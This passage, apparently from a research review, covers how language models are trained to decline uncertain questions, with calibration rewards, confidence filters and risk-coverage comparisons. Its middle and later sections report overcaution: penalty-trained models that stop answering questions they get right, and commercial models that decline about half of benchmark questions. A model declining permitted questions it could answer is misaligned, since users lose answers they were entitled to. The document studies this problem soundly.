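Another approach requires the model to answer every question and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

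c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 100% confidence, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, or 0.2 on average. If it states 60%, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, or 0.36 on average, which is the highest average possible. The first c in the formula rewards correct answers. Without it, a model could get a perfect score by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in them.

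Wu and colleagues derived the same formula by averaging a rescaled penalty over every threshold from 0 to 1. Rewarding accurate confidence therefore trains a model for all thresholds at once, without the noise of picking one at random.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions with accompanying documents, after removing some of the documents that contained the answers. The average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 37 percentage points with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward and 3 points with the new reward. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% and 62.1% respectively. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the gap only to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from the new reward.

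The improvement carries over only partly to other questions. On six other datasets, the gap was 21 points with the new reward and 46 with the ordinary one. Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and then tested it on SimpleQA, where it got about 6% of the questions right. Training cut its calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46, but its average stated confidence must still have been around 50%.

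### Comparing methods at the same answer rate

A product can make a model decline by withholding every answer whose stated confidence is below a threshold. Each threshold determines how often the product answers and what share of the answers shown are wrong. Plotting these two rates against each other for different thresholds gives a risk-coverage curve.

Suppose model E answers 100 questions, and a filter shows only the answers it is most confident in.

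| Answer rate | Wrong answers shown | Share of shown answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 5% |
| 40% | 4 | 10% |
| 60% | 10 | 17% |
| 80% | 21 | 26% |
| 100% | 36 | 36% |

Model F learned to decline during training. It answers 40 of the same 100 questions and gets 5 of those 40 wrong, an error rate of 12.5%. E with a filter is the better system, because it is wrong only 10% of the time at the same answer rate. Comparing F with unfiltered E, which is wrong 36% of the time, would make the training look more successful than it was. Counting errors per hundred questions asked would also obscure the difference, because a model can lower that number by declining at random.

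*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison with three small models and three sets of factual questions. It points out that a method can reduce errors at a given answer rate either by giving better answers or by withholding more of the wrong ones.

The first comparison was between TruthRL and filters applied to the same models before that training. One filter asked each question ten more times and measured how far the answers agreed in meaning. About 85% of the answers it withheld were wrong. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model had got about 84% wrong, so TruthRL was no better than the filter at choosing what to hold back. It made fewer errors when both answered the same share of questions, but only because training had improved its answers.

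The researchers then trained the models with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward and filtered their answers using a probe of their internal activity. At the same answer rates, this combination had a lower share of wrong answers than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. The advantage came from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. The combination did very slightly worse on the other two models, so the two methods are best treated as about equal.

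Right-or-wrong rewards stop a model from declining, but this result suggests that they leave most of its information about which answers are doubtful intact. That information may become harder to access, though. Accuracy training often made Llama's outputs a worse guide to its errors, while a probe fitted after training worked about as well as before.

### Why training fixes the answer rate

A filter's operator can change its threshold at any time, but a model trained to decline has only one answer rate. In principle, developers could get different rates by training several versions with different scores for declining. Zhang and colleagues tried this with TruthRL. When declining scored −1, the same as an error, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9 its answer rate dropped abruptly, and raising the score to 0 had little further effect. In their main tests, changing the score from −0.5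 to +0.5 moved the answer rate by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine cases.

The range is sometimes wider. When Wei and colleagues made the same change on CRAG, the question set they used for training, the answer rate fell from about 85% to 66%. The difference may be because their model had documents to read, while the models in the newer study answered from memory.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why trained models get stuck. If a model would lose points on average by answering every question, training makes it less likely to answer in general, including on questions it would get right, because the same parts of the model handle those questions and the ones it would get wrong.

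If a is the model's probability of answering, the training signal is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 50% but only about 0.001 when a is 0.1%. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore gets hardly any signal to start again. Developers often add a training term that pulls a model back towards its original behavior, but this pull shrinks by the same factor.

GRPO, the algorithm behind TruthRL, can also cancel the effect of the penalty size that developers chose, because it divides by the spread of the rewards. If seven of eight attempts decline and the other is wrong, the wrong answer scores −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. If the other is right, it scores +2.65. So once a model rarely answers, its effective confidence threshold is 50%, even if the developers wanted 90%.

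Che and colleagues tested the theory on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They picked 500 questions that it answered correctly at least 94% of the time when it had to answer. Within ten steps of training with an error penalty, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to under 1%. When they removed the reward signal for the hard questions in the training mix, the probability stayed at 100%, so the penalties on hard questions had made the model decline easy ones. A larger model recovered, but only after more than 6,000 steps and in a single run.

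The researchers deliberately chose a mix of questions on which answering everything loses points, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice. They suggest TruthRL avoided it because its training questions may have been easier or come with documents, but that may not fully explain it. Without documents, the Llama version that answered everything got 57% of the CRAG test questions wrong, yet the model trained with the three-level reward still answered 55% of the test questions.

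One proposed remedy is to make the model answer every question during training, reward it for accurate confidence as well as correctness, and apply a confidence threshold for declining only when people use it.

### How well a filter transfers

Terven and colleagues show both the promise and the main weakness of a filter. They trained a separate component on 8,000 of Qwen3-14B's answers to trivia questions to predict whether the model's answers were right. They compared this with a simpler filter that prompted Qwen3-14B to judge whether each answer was true and used a separate set of questions to adjust the model's confidence.

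At a threshold of 65%, both filters showed about 40% of the answers to new TriviaQA questions. Of the answers shown, 23% were wrong with the simple filter and 16% with the trained one. At 85%, the simple filter showed only two of 2,000 answers, while the trained one showed 21%, of which 11% were wrong. The researchers also tried several ways of training the model itself to decline, but none of the changes they compared gave a consistent improvement, even though these runs took about twelve times as long as training the filters.

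The trained filter did much worse on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. At the 85% threshold, 34% of the answers it showed were wrong, more than twice the intended maximum. Averaged over both thresholds, it scored slightly below zero, which is the score for declining every question. The automatic grader was too strict. In a sample of 150 responses, it marked 40 wrong that a human reviewer judged right. Correcting these cases raised the filter's score, but it remained below zero.

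### The cost of declining too often

GPT-5-Mini declined 49.67% of the questions in *KGHaluBench* and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.40%, while GPT-5 declined only 10%. When the models did respond, GPT-5-Mini described the wrong person or thing 7.7% of the time and GPT-5 did so 8.2% of the time.

Per hundred questions, GPT-5-Mini therefore gave about 4 responses about the wrong subject and 46 about the right one, while GPT-5 gave about 7 and 83. The smaller model avoided three or four serious errors but gave 36 fewer responses that were at least about the right subject. It probably knows less, so some of that loss was unavoidable. To find out how much, the researchers would have had to make it answer the questions it declined. Their count of declined questions also includes refusals and deflections, which may be unrelated to a lack of knowledge.

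A user who gets no answer has to look elsewhere, perhaps by asking a less careful chatbot. The researchers suggest "constructive abstention", in which the model tells the user how to find reliable information.

A product could also show the whole answer and highlight the doubtful parts. Wu and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence in each step of a mathematical solution, so that an interface could mark steps that fall below a confidence threshold set by the user. After training, the model gave a correct step higher confidence than an incorrect one 79% of the time, up from 62% before. That makes the highlighting useful, but it would still miss many wrong steps.

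### Who should set the threshold

A pub-quiz player might want to see 80 of model E's answers, while someone checking drug doses might want only 20. This is a strong argument for keeping the threshold outside the model. Wu and colleagues want users to specify the threshold, and Wei and colleagues let the value of declining depend on where the model is used.

Users know best what they plan to do with an answer. But few could say whether they want a confidence threshold of 70% or 90%, and a wrong answer may harm someone else. A hospital or law firm that provides a chatbot is better able to set a minimum for its staff, who could then choose a stricter one.

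Whoever chooses the threshold also has to check it on the kinds of questions people will ask. A user who requested 85% confidence from the filter on NQ-Open would have received answers that were right only about two-thirds of the time under the original grading. Developers can help by reporting a model's accuracy at each confidence level, separately for subjects such as medicine and law.

### Whether search removes the problem

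Searching for documents can fill gaps in a model's knowledge, but OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions cannot be answered.

Search can also make a model less cautious without making it much more accurate. In tests by Wei and colleagues before training, retrieved documents raised Llama's share of right answers from 32% to 38%. But the model declined to answer about half as often, and its share of wrong answers rose slightly, from 53% to 54%. Qwen2.5-7B benefited more, with its share of wrong answers falling from 61% to 47%.

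Combining search with the three-level reward worked best. When Llama was trained with this reward, adding documents raised the share of correct answers from 31% to 44%, while errors fell slightly to 19%. Search mostly added knowledge, and the reward kept the model from guessing when the documents were not enough.

That restraint matters most on questions that require several steps. On MuSiQue, a set of such questions, Llama, when given documents, got 12.5% right and 73% wrong before training. After training with the three-level reward, it got 15% right and 16% wrong, and declined 69%. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested their combination of accuracy training and a filter on models that use search, so it is unclear whether a filter would work as well for those models.
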